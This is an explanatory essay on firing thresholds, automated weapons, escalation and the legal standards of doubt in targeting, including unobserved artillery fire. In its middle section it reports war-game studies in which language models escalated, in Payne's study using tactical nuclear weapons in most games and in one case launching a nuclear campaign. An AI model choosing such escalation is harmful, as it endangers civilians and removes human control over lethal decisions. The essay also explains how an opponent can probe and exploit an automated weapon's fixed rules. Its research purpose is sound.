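The earlier checkpoint example assumed that 80% of harmless drivers and only 5% of bombers obey a signal to stop. The 5% figure makes sense if the stopping line is so far out that a bomber who obeys has to give up the attack. If the bomb can reach the guards from the line, a bomber can obey and still attack. Suppose 95% of bombers do obey. Of 1,000 cars, 803 stop, and 19 of those (2.4%) carry bombs. Of the 197 that drive on, only one (about 0.5%) carries a bomb. Ignoring the signal is now slight evidence of innocence, so soldiers who shoot at cars that drive on are shooting at the safer group.

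An instruction works when obeying it is much harder for attackers than for everyone else, and when everyone else can see and understand it. Instructions that only require people to say something usually fail the first test, because a bomber can shout "I'm a farmer" as easily as a farmer can.

Nonbinding talk can still help sometimes. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, each government calls itself a dove or a hawk before deciding whether to arm. In the equilibrium they construct, the most aggressive governments say "dove" so that they can arm against a trusting opponent. Their historical example is Hitler, who signed a naval accord in 1935 limiting the German fleet to 35% of the British one, with no intention of respecting it. Moderately tough governments say "hawk" because above all they want to know what the other side will do and match it. Because these governments identify themselves, ordinary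 governments can trust anyone who says "dove" as long as liars are rare, and the probability of an arms race falls from one to nearly zero. Baliga and Sjöström add that talk cannot solve the problem when a faulty warning system causes it, as in Schelling's later model.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) found a similar pattern when AI language models played an attack-or-wait game that ended at the first attack. Without messages, 52 of 80 games ended in war, compared with 34 of 80 when the players could exchange non-binding messages. Wars in which both sides attacked at once fell from 27 to 7, while one-sided attacks rose from 25 to 27. The messages seem to have prevented attacks made out of fear, but not attacks that players meant to make anyway. The game was harsher than Schelling's, though, because attacking a peaceful opponent brought the best payoff.

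### Secret rules, published rules and rules in a machine

Publishing a stopping line tells innocent drivers where to stop and gives a bomber little help, because stopping there would ruin the attack. But if a force publishes the speed that triggers a gun, a fighter can stay just below it with almost no effect on the attack. This favors publishing instructions and hiding indicators, although civilians such as farmers can't deliberately avoid indicators they don't know about. The Department of Defense took roughly this approach when it blacked out most of the example indicators in the standing rules.

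Keeping a firing rule secret can also be dangerous between armies. *Regional Net Assessment Amphibious Warfare Simulation* (2014), a war game report that the Pentagon later released, describes Chinese players who took care not to strike American forces but did not realise that another of their attacks was enough to bring the United States in. The American side then crossed China's own red line by striking the Chinese mainland.

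Firing rules rarely stay secret for long, because every shot reveals something about them, and a machine's rule may be especially easy to work out. Take a gun that fires at any vehicle above some secret speed between 0 and 64 kilometres an hour. An opponent with remote-controlled cars, who halves the range of possible limits with each run, can find the limit to within one kilometre an hour in six runs. A human crew's limit varies with the soldier and the day, and the crew might notice that someone was testing it. If an army installs the same software in all its guns, what an opponent learns from one applies to the rest until the army updates the software.

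An opponent can also turn a fixed rule against its owner. The gun on the mast returns fire at the source of any shots, so a fighter could fire a few rounds from beside an occupied farmhouse and leave before the gun shoots at the house. Schelling mentions the same danger between states, where a third party might start a war with an attack that either side could have made. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) suggests that the speed of automated forces and their owners' inexperience with them would add to this risk and might help the culprit stay anonymous.

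Yet a fixed rule could also make restraint more believable. Schelling saw that two sides who agreed to be less trigger-happy could not check on each other, because an inspector can examine a radar but not how long an officer will wait to be sure. But an inspector could examine an automated gun's code. If B can confirm that A's guns never fire first except by mistake, B's estimate of P should fall towards the guns' false alarm rate. However, A could change the code the day after the inspection, and the inspection itself would show B how to exploit it. CNAS (2024), an American think tank, proposes that the United States and China base verifiable measures for uncrewed ships and aircraft on existing maritime and air safety rules. The other side can see from outside whether a craft is following rules about how it moves.

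The experimental evidence on machines and credibility concerns threats rather than restraint. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) asked British members of parliament and two samples of the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and was warning NATO to stay out. Some read that an automated system would carry out Russia's nuclear threat. All three studies found some evidence that automation made such a threat more credible or more effective than one left to humans, but the results were inconsistent. Automation could also backfire, as the automated threat made the public more supportive of military spending than a vague threat did.

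### Automated forces against each other

NDU Press (2023) distinguishes accidental escalation, which starts with an unintended event, from inadvertent escalation, in which a side acts deliberately but doesn't foresee that the other will see the act as escalation. An accident can set off a long exchange even when every later step follows the rules. Suppose each side has a gun that automatically returns fire. If one gun fires at a false alarm, the other correctly detects incoming shots and fires back. From then on both guns work as designed, and nothing in either rule stops the exchange. If each side has 100 such guns and each gun has one false alarm every 1,000 days, an exchange will start about every five days.

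RAND, an American research organisation, explored this problem in a game with human players for its report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). One of the game's designers explains in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance a dominant China, and everyone had autonomous systems. Players switched their systems to different levels of autonomy to show resolve. The machines' speed then led to unintended escalation, and the first human deaths changed the mood of the game. RAND also judged that machines would probably be worse than people at recognising an attempt to de-escalate. This was a single exploratory game, so it is weak evidence of how often these outcomes would occur.

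Games between language models are cheaper to repeat than games between people. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) tested five off-the-shelf models in such games. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), all five showed some form of escalation even when peaceful options were available.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models lead rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action. The program occasionally replaced a side's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that side knew it was an accident. Depending on the model, players used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% to 86% of their games, and none chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was so predictably restrained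 that opponents learned to escalate against it, and it lost every such game. In a game with a deadline, it held back for 18 turns, and its opponent, Gemini, cited that record in predicting that GPT-5.2 would stay below the nuclear threshold. On the last turn, GPT-5.2 chose a broad nuclear campaign, which one of the program's random accidents turned into all-out war.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that results like these come from the design of the game. They gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear powers and let them set their own aims and write their own moves, whereas Payne's players had to choose moves from a list. The players avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson ordered that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran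 each version only a few times, so they can't say whether the order or the freedom to write moves mattered more. These games are more relevant to AI systems that advise commanders than to a gun that only returns fire.

The people who set the rules may not allow for a machine's mistakes, though an opponent deciding whether to strike first would care a good deal about how often the weapon fires by mistake. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) asked 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, to recommend rules of engagement for an AI-enabled weapon during a crisis near Taiwan. The game varied how accurate teams were told the weapon was and how well trained its crew was, but neither had a detectable effect on the rules they recommended. In the next move the weapon misfired and caused casualties among Chinese militia, and the teams' response depended on whether China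 seemed to want escalation. With only 48 teams, the study could have missed a modest effect of accuracy or training.

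## What the law requires when doubt remains

The law of armed conflict limits how low a force may set its firing threshold. The main treaty is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions and governs wars between states. It sets no numerical threshold, and lawyers still disagree about how much doubt it allows.

### The rules in the Protocol

Under the principle of distinction in Article 48, the parties to a conflict must distinguish civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct operations only against the military ones. Civilians lose their protection for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities, so a farmer who picks up a rifle and shoots at the patrol is a lawful target while he does it.

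Under Article 50(1), if there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, they count as one. Article 52(3) creates a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. An attacker who doubts whether the enemy is using a house for military action must presume that it isn't.

Article 51(4) bans indiscriminate attacks, including those not directed at a specific military objective. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.

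The firing-threshold formula subtracted deaths in the ditch from the benefit of stopping the attack. In law, each rule is a separate test. It is unlawful to cause excessive harm to a family behind the figure in the smoke, even if he is almost certainly the rifleman, or to shoot at someone who is probably a farmer because the ditch is empty.

The doubt rules bind 174 states but not the United States, as the law professor Michael Schmitt notes in *Handling Uncertainty in the Law of Attack* (2023), published on Articles of War, a blog run from the West Point military academy. States outside the treaty must still follow customary law, which arises from what states do because they believe the law requires it. Distinction and proportionality are both custom, but the status of the doubt rules is less settled. The appeals chamber of the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia treated the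 presumption about people as custom in 2004. The United States long disputed this, but it accepted the wording about objects in 1999, when it joined a protocol on mines. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, on cyber operations, reports that its experts agreed that the presumption about people is custom but disagreed on whether there is one for objects.

### How much doubt bars an attack

Taken literally, Article 50(1) would forbid most shooting in any war where fighters dress as civilians, because some doubt nearly always remains. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, reject that reading, arguing that states have never fought that way. The drafting history doesn't settle how much doubt is too much. At the conference that wrote the Protocol, Belgium and Britain proposed that the presumption of civilian status should end once there were "reasonable grounds for supposing that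 he is about to commit a hostile act", a test close to the modern idea of hostile intent. Australia wanted the presumption to last until something else established the person's status. The delegates rejected both proposals.

Courts and military manuals have since broadly agreed that speculation is never enough to justify an attack and that some doubt is acceptable. Between those limits, they mostly rely on reasonableness. In the Galić judgment of 2003, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that nobody may attack a person when it is not reasonable to believe, on the information the attacker has, that the person is a combatant. Under an expert manual on air and missile warfare, an attacker must hold back when the doubt would make a reasonable attacker do so. This gives little guidance to a patrol leader who is trying to work out what is reasonable.

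Under Britain's manual, a person gets the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is "substantial", and this rule does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asks for as much certainty as soldiers can reasonably achieve in the circumstances, including the intelligence they have, the urgency of the situation, and the harm a wrong decision would do to them and to civilians.

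American troops usually need positive identification, defined as "reasonable certainty". Schmitt and Schauss regard this as a policy that often demands more than the law does, so it doesn't determine what the law requires. They also think the word "positive" misleads soldiers into expecting one fixed level of certainty. Governments can still adopt a fixed level as policy. In 2013, for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields, the White House required "near certainty" both about the target and that no non-combatants would be harmed.

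### Certainty that depends on the stakes

A fixed standard is easier to teach and to enforce, but it requires the same certainty before shooting at a lone sentry as at a suspected truck bomb. Schmitt and Schauss argue that the law's standard moves: the more valuable the target, the more uncertainty an attacker may accept. They express this as an inequality:

VDE × PDE > VUH × PUH

VDE is the value of the effect that the attacker wants, and PDE is the probability of achieving it. VUH is the weight of the harm if the target turns out to be a civilian, and PUH is the probability of that harm. They then break down the two probabilities:

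PDE = PTI × PKD × NKD

PUH = PTM × PKD

PTI is the probability that the attacker has identified the target correctly, and PTM is the probability of a mistake. PKD is the probability that the attack kills or damages what it hits. NKD measures how closely that death or damage is connected to the effect the attacker wants. If the attacker wants to disrupt an insurgent group by killing its commander, NKD is high when the group depends on him and low when a capable deputy can take over at once.

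For an attack on a person, this is the firing threshold with different symbols. PTI is p, PTM is 1 − p, and PKD is usually the same on both sides and cancels out. The attack passes if p > VUH / (VUH + NKD × VDE). If NKD is 0.9 and the effect of killing the commander is weighted ten times as heavily as a civilian's death, the threshold is 10%. For an ordinary fighter, if that effect is weighted the same as a civilian's death, the threshold is about 53%.

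Schmitt and Schauss would not accept these percentages as law. They warn against applying the inequality mechanically, say that nobody can put exact numbers on its terms, and decline to say where the threshold lies. Their VDE measures military advantage, which may not save anyone's life that day, whereas M in the earlier formula was the number of deaths an attack would cause. So whether a shot raises or lowers the expected number of deaths does not settle whether it is lawful.

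In *Targeting, Command Judgment, and a Proposed Quantum of Information Component* (2012), Geoffrey Corn, a former US Army lawyer, also proposes a standard that varies, but in steps. He borrows the steps from American search law, where police need less evidence to pat down a suspect than to search a home. An attacker would need more information when a mistake would be more serious and when targets of that kind are less likely to be military.

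| Suspected target | Corn's standard | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy troops, equipment and bases | Reasonable suspicion | A specific fact, read with military experience |
| Houses, bridges and other civilian places | Probable cause | A fair probability |
| Civilians who may be taking part in the fighting | Preponderance of the evidence | More likely than not |
| Suspected fighters far from active hostilities | Clear and convincing evidence | A high probability |

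Corn sets the first step low partly because armies fire on places where they predict the enemy will be, often without confirmation, and requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt would make this impossible. At the tree line, where fighters dress like farmers, the patrol leader would need a probability above 50%, although the formula gave a threshold of 38% for a fair shot. Against a uniformed army, a glimpse of a helmet might be enough.

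The steps are easier to teach than an inequality. But the leader has to know what kind of target this is before choosing a standard, and that may be what is in doubt. The order of the steps is also a little odd, because a commander could bomb a house on evidence too weak to justify shooting the man in its doorway. Corn answers that the rule of proportionality protects the people inside.

### The case for a minimum

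The strongest alternative is Haque's minimum of reasonable belief. Schmitt and Schauss use his example of a soldier who sees three armed men to show how his requirement rises above that minimum. If the men threaten nobody, the soldier must be reasonably convinced that they are insurgents. If they seem about to attack a similar number of people, reasonable confidence is enough. If they seem about to attack many more, the soldier needs only the minimum, a reasonable belief. Haque later tightened this minimum so that the evidence for the belief must clearly outweigh the evidence against it and be reliable enough to support a belief at all.

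A minimum is most clearly attractive when the target is very valuable. Suppose ten men walk out of a building, and the patrol knows that one is the insurgent commander and the other nine are civilians. The evidence supports a probability of exactly 10% for each man, so it isn't speculation. If the commander were slightly more valuable than the one in the example above, the inequality would favour shooting any of the ten. Yet nobody could reasonably believe that any particular man is the commander. Under a moving standard with no minimum, an innocent man is less safe if he happens to resemble somebody important.

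Schmitt and Schauss object that Haque brings moral philosophy into the law from outside. This seems hasty, since the test in the Galić judgment is also whether it is reasonable to believe that the person is a combatant. They argue more convincingly that the law already balances military advantage against harm to civilians in the rule of proportionality. But that rule concerns people near a military target. Distinction forbids attacking civilians themselves, whatever the advantage, so the comparison doesn't show that a big enough advantage can make up for weak identification.

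However, the ICRC's guidance and the British manual both let the acceptable level of doubt vary with the circumstances, and a rule that ignored urgency would be hard to follow under fire. The authorities fit best with a standard that always requires at least reasonable belief and requires more in some circumstances. The disagreement matters most at the checkpoint, where a standard with no minimum might let soldiers shoot the driver who ignored the signal if the suspected bomb could kill enough people, which Haque's standard would not allow.

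### What the attacker could have known

In late 1944, General Lothar Rendulic ordered German troops to devastate Finnmark, in northern Norway, as they retreated. He expected Soviet forces to pursue them, but they did not. In the Hostage Case, an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of this charge in 1948 but convicted him of other crimes. The judges held that he could honestly have concluded that the destruction was necessary, given the facts as they appeared to him at the time.

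Lawyers now speak of the Rendulic rule, which judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them when they acted and not on what came out later. The US Law of War Manual cites the Hostage Case in support of its own requirement of good faith. The rule protects a patrol leader who has good reason to take a farmer for the rifleman. It doesn't help one who fires on a hunch, even if the bullet happens to hit the right man. (Whether a wrong shot is also a crime depends partly on what the shooter knew and intended.)

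Honest ignorance is no excuse if the attacker could feasibly have found out the facts, for instance by using the drone left in the truck. But what counts as "feasible" depends partly on military needs. According to Schmitt's Articles of War post, an alternative is not legally feasible if it would sacrifice the expected military advantage. So the patrol would probably have to launch the drone if the rifleman had stopped firing and the leader had time to wait, but not if the delay would let the rifleman kill someone.

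Better sensors may therefore raise the standard. In the thesis *Know Your Enemy*, Marchant (2019) compares American, British and German practice and argues that two decades of progress in surveillance have made the legal standard stricter, while conceding that the position is far from clear. If this is right, an army with good drones must check more than an army without them, and a government can reduce what its commanders must do by giving them less equipment or fewer analysts.

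### The American manual and American policy

The Pentagon's 2015 Law of War Manual denied that customary law contained any "legal presumption of civilian status". Schmitt and two other lawyers called this a mistake in 2016, and the Pentagon changed its position on 31 July 2023. Commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. The update also added a subsection on feasible precautions to verify targets, according to the General Counsel's announcement in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*.

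The revised manual still allows attacks when some doubt remains, as long as commanders act in good faith, take feasible steps to verify the target and try to reduce harm to civilians. What is reasonable may depend on the time and resources available, the risks to civilians and friendly forces, and the expected military advantage. The manual's presumption settles the matter when there is no evidence, but the manual doesn't specify how strongly evidence must "indicate" a military target to displace it. It is therefore unclear whether the earlier sensor alarm would be enough, since it was evidence of an attacker but left only a 27% chance of one.

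Some military lawyers disliked even this. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, in Articles of War's *The Civilian Presumption Misnomer* (2023), object to calling the duty a presumption. Articles of War's *Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status* questions whether the new text reflects what American forces do. In a 2019 handbook, the Army and Marine Corps had already told troops to treat people whose status was in doubt as civilians, but as a matter of practice rather than law. Voss (2023), in *Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department’s Law of War Manual*, considers the changes significant but confusing to implement. Schmitt supports the changes but accepts that the word "presumption" could make troops too cautious.

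The Pentagon does not appear to have revised this passage since, but its policy on civilian harm has changed a great deal. In 2022 it launched a programme that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that the administration had also lowered the level of authority needed to approve lethal force and broadened the categories of targets. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work.

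Hegseth made the cuts against the advice of senior officers (Rose and Allam, 2026, *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*). The backlash may lead to a partial restoration. Members of Congress warned that the administration might be breaking the law (Rose, 2026, *Hegseth “defunded, impeded” efforts to protect civilians, lawmakers say*). In September 2026, the United States sent no delegation to a meeting of a civilian-protection group it had helped found (Allam and Rose, 2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*).

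The Pentagon has acknowledged that its operations killed 153 civilians and injured 243 in 2025 (Zahn, *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps*, 2026). The count leaves out everyone who died in strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific (CBS News, *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says*, 2026). The totals do not separate people whom troops mistook for targets from those who were near a target. The cuts do not change the legal minimum, but a commander with fewer analysts may know less when deciding whether to attack, and under the Rendulic rule, the commander is judged on that more limited information.

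### Firing in self-defence

Most of the soldiers in Gaston's study said that nearly all their firing in Afghanistan was in self-defence or in response to hostile intent. In principle, the Protocol's rules should still apply, because Article 49 defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence". None of the four countries in the study disputes that the law of armed conflict governs its soldiers' use of force, although the American manual treats self-defence as an independent justification that often applies alongside that law.

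The two approaches give the same result for someone who is shooting at the patrol, because that person is also taking a direct part in hostilities, but they can give different ones for the shepherd with the phone. Under the doubt rule, he counts as a civilian unless there is enough evidence that he is helping an attack. The rule on hostile intent has no such presumption and depends on whether the soldier perceives an imminent threat.

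Proportionality also changes meaning. In self-defence, the soldier's response must be proportionate to the threat, whereas the Protocol prohibits harm to civilians that is excessive in relation to the military advantage. The patrol may fire no more than it needs to stop the rifleman and still do excessive harm to the family behind him.

Military and civilian lawyers told Gaston that self-defence cases were harder to investigate because reviewers deferred to soldiers' perception of the threat. Some soldiers interpreted hostile intent very broadly. After the American troops in Helmand shot the man with the yellow jerry can, they asked for permission to shoot whoever came to collect his body, again citing hostile intent, but didn't get it, according to a journalist who was with them. The United States has also justified air strikes as self-defence, because its definition covers partner forces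 over a wide area. One such strike, in March 2016, hit a training camp in Somalia and killed an estimated 150 alleged fighters.

*Tackling Tough Calls* (2016), by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, traces part of the problem to the wording of the standing rules. The rules define "imminent" only by what it does not necessarily mean, so soldiers have to rely on their own impressions. They also set no limit on how far off a threat can be and still count as imminent. The clinic recommends a narrower definition and more detailed guidance.

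It also collects United Nations figures for Afghanistan from 2008 to 2013. Air strikes, searches and incidents at checkpoints and convoys killed 2,050 civilians, about 70% of the civilians killed by Afghan government forces and their allies. Soldiers often judge hostile intent in such operations, but nobody has published how many of these deaths resulted from a wrong judgement. One investigation did find that seven of the 15 people killed in a raid in December 2010 were civilians whom troops had shot because of perceived hostile intent.

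Soldiers reply that they can't wait for a bomber to prove his intentions. A British soldier told Gaston that a narrow right of self-defence meant "a much higher risk of guys going home in bodybags", and another complained of having to fight with one hand tied behind his back. Tight rules can endanger civilians too. A human rights investigator said that armed gangs in the Central African Republic knew French soldiers could do little to stop them and threw pieces of their victims' flesh at the troops.

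The clinic accepts that troops must be able to defend themselves, and argues that better rules can save civilians without unduly endangering soldiers. Its best evidence comes from checkpoints and convoys, where civilian deaths fell from 38 in 2011 to 14 in 2012, a year in which the international force issued new procedures. Deaths rose to 31 in 2013, when Afghan forces caused most of them. The figures aren't adjusted for the number of troops or the amount of fighting, and they don't show whether any soldiers died because of the new procedures.

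## Permission to fire into places no one can see

Soldiers at the checkpoint can see the car they are judging, but much of the fire in a war lands where nobody on the firing side can see. The Lieber Institute's *Unobserved Fires and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2023), by the military lawyers Janine Fetchik and Matt Montazzoli, quotes the US Army's definition, under which fire is observed if an observer can see where it lands and correct the aim, and unobserved if nobody can. An artillery crew several kilometres back cannot see its target, but its fire is still observed if a soldier on a hill watches the shells burst and radios corrections.

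An observer can notice before the first shot that a bus has stopped beside the target. If the shell hits the wrong farm, the observer can see that and redirect or stop the next shot. An army that fires without an observer can do neither, and it may never find out whom it hit.

### Five forms of unobserved fire

The simplest form of firing into a place no one can see is suppressing fire into smoke at a tree line. The patrol's evidence is the enemy's shooting, which gives a direction and perhaps a flash. The patrol mainly wants to keep an enemy rifleman's head down while its people move, so the fire can succeed without hitting anyone. It fails if he has already moved along a ditch, and it can harm anyone else lying where the patrol is firing.

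Armies also fire into places they cannot see before anyone has shot at them. *The Limits of Fire Support* (Hawkins, 2013), a history of American artillery in Vietnam, describes a brigade in the Mekong Delta that recommended shelling and bombing "likely and known positions" near river bends before its boats reached the bends. The evidence for a likely position was that the bend would be a good place for an ambush.

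Reconnaissance by fire means shooting at a suspected position to make a hidden enemy react. The shooters have little evidence beforehand, because the shot is meant to produce it. If a person behind a hedge has a 30% chance of being a fighter rather than a civilian, and a fighter would return fire 60% of the time, then someone who doesn't shoot back still has about a 15% chance of being a fighter. A disciplined enemy can therefore escape detection by holding fire. Running is a worse guide. If half of civilians run from the bullets but only 30% of fighters do, a person who runs has only about a 20% chance of being a fighter. The practice also raises a legal problem, because an attacker must do what is feasible to check a target before shooting at it, and reconnaissance by fire uses the shooting as the check.

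Harassment and interdiction fire drops shells at irregular times on trails, crossroads and other places the enemy might use. In Vietnam, staff officers picked the points hours ahead from whatever intelligence they had. The aim was to hinder movement and lower morale, and few gunners expected to kill many people. James Van Fleet, who commanded the American Eighth Army in the Korean War, defended the idea to Congress, arguing that early shelling could prevent an attack and that waiting for the attack was generally too late. But farmers or anyone else may be on the trail when the shells land.

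Counter-battery fire is aimed at the enemy's guns. A radar tracks part of a shell's arc, and a computer calculates roughly where it was fired from. This is far better evidence than a guess from a map, because somebody certainly fired from about that place. The reply has to be quick to destroy the gun or make its crew stop and move. The U.S. Marine Corps' *US Marines In Vietnam The Defining Year 1968* quotes a Colonel Balzer on how Marines answered rocket attacks. They worked out the positions of friendly troops and likely launch sites in advance, so battery commanders could fire on their own authority. One battery replied in under fifteen seconds, but Balzer regarded the first rockets of any attack as "free" for the enemy. Those Marines had observers in towers who could see the rockets. A battery that relies on radar alone is under the same pressure to hurry, but its crew can't see whether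 the mortar was in a field or a schoolyard.

An attacker can strike the source of an electronic emission without seeing it. An air-defence radar, for example, has to transmit in order to work, and some types send out a signal that no civilian device produces. The attacker can aim at that signal from far beyond anyone's view, to destroy the radar or frighten its crew into switching it off. Some weapons search an area for such signals by themselves. The signal can be excellent evidence of what the target is, but it is the same whether the radar stands in a barracks or beside a clinic. The crew may also switch off the radar and drive away while the missile is in the air, or set up a decoy transmitter somewhere else.

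### How the substitutes for looking decay

In each of these cases, the attacker relies on something other than a view of the target: incoming fire, a distinctive signal, a belief that civilians have left, or a warning for them to leave. All of these go out of date, though at very different speeds.

Incoming fire is good evidence about a place only until the shooter leaves. Suppose half of all mortar crews leave within two minutes of firing, and half of those remaining leave in each two minutes after that. After six minutes, only one crew in eight is still there, while the family next door is probably still at home. In the firing-threshold formula, each minute of delay lowers e but not h.

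A signal stays reliable while the transmitter is on and the enemy hasn't learned to copy it. Once a radar goes silent, the attacker has only its last known position, which may soon be useless if the radar is on a truck.

An army usually goes on believing that an area is empty long after the facts behind that belief have changed. Suppose ten fighters move into a valley with 400 villagers. If everyone moves about equally often, a movement detected by a sensor has a 2% chance of being a fighter. If 95% of the villagers then leave, 20 remain, and the chance rises to one in three. If 40 come back to feed their animals and bring in the harvest, it drops to one in seven, but the army's map may still show the valley as empty. Even one in three is below the 50% threshold for blind fire in the earlier example. The villagers who stay behind are likely to include the old, the sick and the people looking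 after them.

A record that a plane dropped warning leaflets shows what the army did, but it doesn't show that anyone read them, had a car or had somewhere to go. In *Reducing the humanitarian impact of the use of explosive weapons*, a 2017 United Nations compilation of military practice, Bagshaw explains that a warning has to work for the people who receive it, by giving them enough time to leave or find shelter. Civilians who stay after a warning do not become lawful targets, and the attacker still has to take every other precaution to protect them.

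### From free-fire zones to rules against blind fire

In Vietnam, American and allied forces had standing permission to fire into free-fire zones, officially "specified strike zones", without getting clearance for each target, on the assumption that the area was empty of civilians and anyone left inside was an enemy.

Most artillery fire outside the free-fire zones was also unobserved. A July 1967 Pentagon study of four army divisions, which Hawkins uses, found that nearly 91% of their artillery missions and 85% of their shells were unobserved. It also found that 65% of all bombs and shells struck "places where the enemy might be", including free-fire zones, usually without reliable information that the enemy was there.

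One night in October 1966, Major General Arthur Collins, who had just taken command of a division, ran out of his tent with a pistol because he mistook artillery fire for an enemy attack. His own gunners were firing nearly 700 shells at unconfirmed targets, and they told him this was routine. At that rate, a single camp would fire about 250,000 shells a year. According to the Pentagon study, such harassment and interdiction fire may have killed as few as 50 to 100 enemy soldiers in all of 1966.

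The study's evidence was, by its own account, fragmentary. This is partly because gunners who can't see where their shells land can't count their misses. After one operation in 1966, the 25th Infantry Division's artillery called its harassment fire effective because the enemy had not mortared the troops for three weeks. The shelling may have worked, or the enemy may not have been planning an attack. The 1st Cavalry Division did have some evidence that such fire hit the enemy, citing a captured fighter whose unit had 25 wounded in one strike.

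American commanders knew about the danger to civilians. In September 1965 William Westmoreland, who led the American forces in Vietnam, issued a directive warning that reconnaissance by fire into hamlets and "poorly selected harassing and interdiction fires" would be counterproductive in the long run. The shelling continued, and Hawkins argues that a shortage of money eventually stopped it. If so, the shortage did more than the directive to protect Vietnamese farmers. Harassment and interdiction fire used nearly 40% of the army's shells before 1968, just over 29% in July 1968 and about 10% by January 1969, and the army almost gave it up in 1970. Budget pressure drove each of these cuts. South Korean units cut back for the same reason in late 1968, while the US Marines and the Australians kept up high rates until late 1970.

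By the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American default had changed. Fetchik and Montazzoli report that the US military prohibited unobserved fire during the invasion except for "immediate defense of friendly forces". The exception would cover the patrol at the tree line, but not a night of shelling crossroads. It could still be broad, since a unit under mortar fire can plausibly call almost any quick return fire immediate defence.

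In Afghanistan, the NATO-led force tightened its rules in steps, several of them after air strikes that killed civilians. Bagshaw sets out the sequence:

| Year | What the commander's directive required |
|---|---|
| 2007 | Air strikes and indirect fire only when troops were taking fire from a compound or faced an imminent threat from it, and had no other way to protect themselves and accomplish the mission |
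| 2008 | Such fire only when there was no other way to protect the troops; accomplishing the mission was no longer a reason |
| 2010 | Before any such fire, the commander approving it had to determine that no civilians were present |
| 2011 | Troops had to presume that civilians were present wherever there was evidence of people living |

The 2010 directive prohibited a strike if the commander could not assess whether civilians were there, except under secret conditions that concerned the risk to troops. This was the reverse of a free-fire zone, where troops could fire without knowing who was inside.

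Fetchik and Montazzoli think the 2010 wording suggests that somebody had to observe the target. They also note that investigators of a mistaken American strike on a hospital faulted the ground commander partly because he "could not observe any fires" on the compound. But the 2010 rule specified what a commander had to know and left open how he came to know it, so a radio intercept or a tip from a villager might have been enough.

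A 2012 US Army handbook for Afghanistan advised gunners to avoid pre-emptive counter-battery fire unless they knew no civilians were at the suspected point of origin. It also advised them to fire a single round and adjust before firing the rest. The African Union's force in Somalia, which had recognised that shelling was undermining its mission, marked hospitals, schools, markets and residential areas on its maps as no-fire zones. It also banned salvoes from its 107-millimetre rocket launchers. Crews could fire one rocket at a group of insurgents and had to record the effect before firing another.

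Governments that draft their own rules can borrow from two unofficial models. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) permits direct fire and observed indirect fire unless a rule restricts them, and forbids unobserved indirect fire unless a rule authorises it. The *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook* has the same defaults. Commanders therefore need written authorisation for unobserved indirect fire, usually from a higher level. The Sanremo text leaves a blank for the drafter to specify when such fire is allowed, so the rule's strictness depends on what a government writes there.

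### Does identifying a target require seeing it?

Fetchik and Montazzoli worry that, after two decades of fighting insurgents under constant drone surveillance, officers now think somebody has to watch every strike. They wrote after an Australian exercise on large-scale war across an archipelago. In such a war, weapons would reach far beyond anyone's view.

Their argument starts from the legal standard, a good-faith judgment on the information available at the time. The standard does not specify any particular sense or sensor. Some purely military equipment gives off a signal that identifies it, so a commander who detects the signal can know that the target is lawful without seeing it. The commander can also use other information to estimate the likely harm to civilians. Their two examples are an enemy fire-control radar transmitting from a military camp and enemy guns in the ruins of a city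 that its people have abandoned, according to intelligence reports. They add that watching the impact is of limited use as a precaution, at least for the first round, because many modern munitions cannot be redirected after launch.

The model rules by Cole and colleagues allow a drafter to accept thermal imaging, electronic intercepts, a magnetic signature or the way a target moves in place of visual identification. In *The Law of Armed Conflict*, a 2025 essay on fighting without modern technology, Blank writes that neither treaty nor custom requires an army to use any particular equipment. But Blank also stresses that an army that loses its drones and satellites must still do what it can to verify its targets, even though less may be feasible. Blank fears that armies without their usual tools will set a very low standard for meeting this duty.

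The radar example is stronger than the ruined city example. The signal identifies the target, and the radar's location inside a military camp is a separate reason to expect few bystanders. If the crew moved the radar to the courtyard of a block of flats, the signal would be just as clear, but the second reason would be gone. In the ruined city, incoming shells show that guns are there, but the intelligence report is the only evidence about civilians. If that report is a week old, it has the same weakness as the map of the valley.

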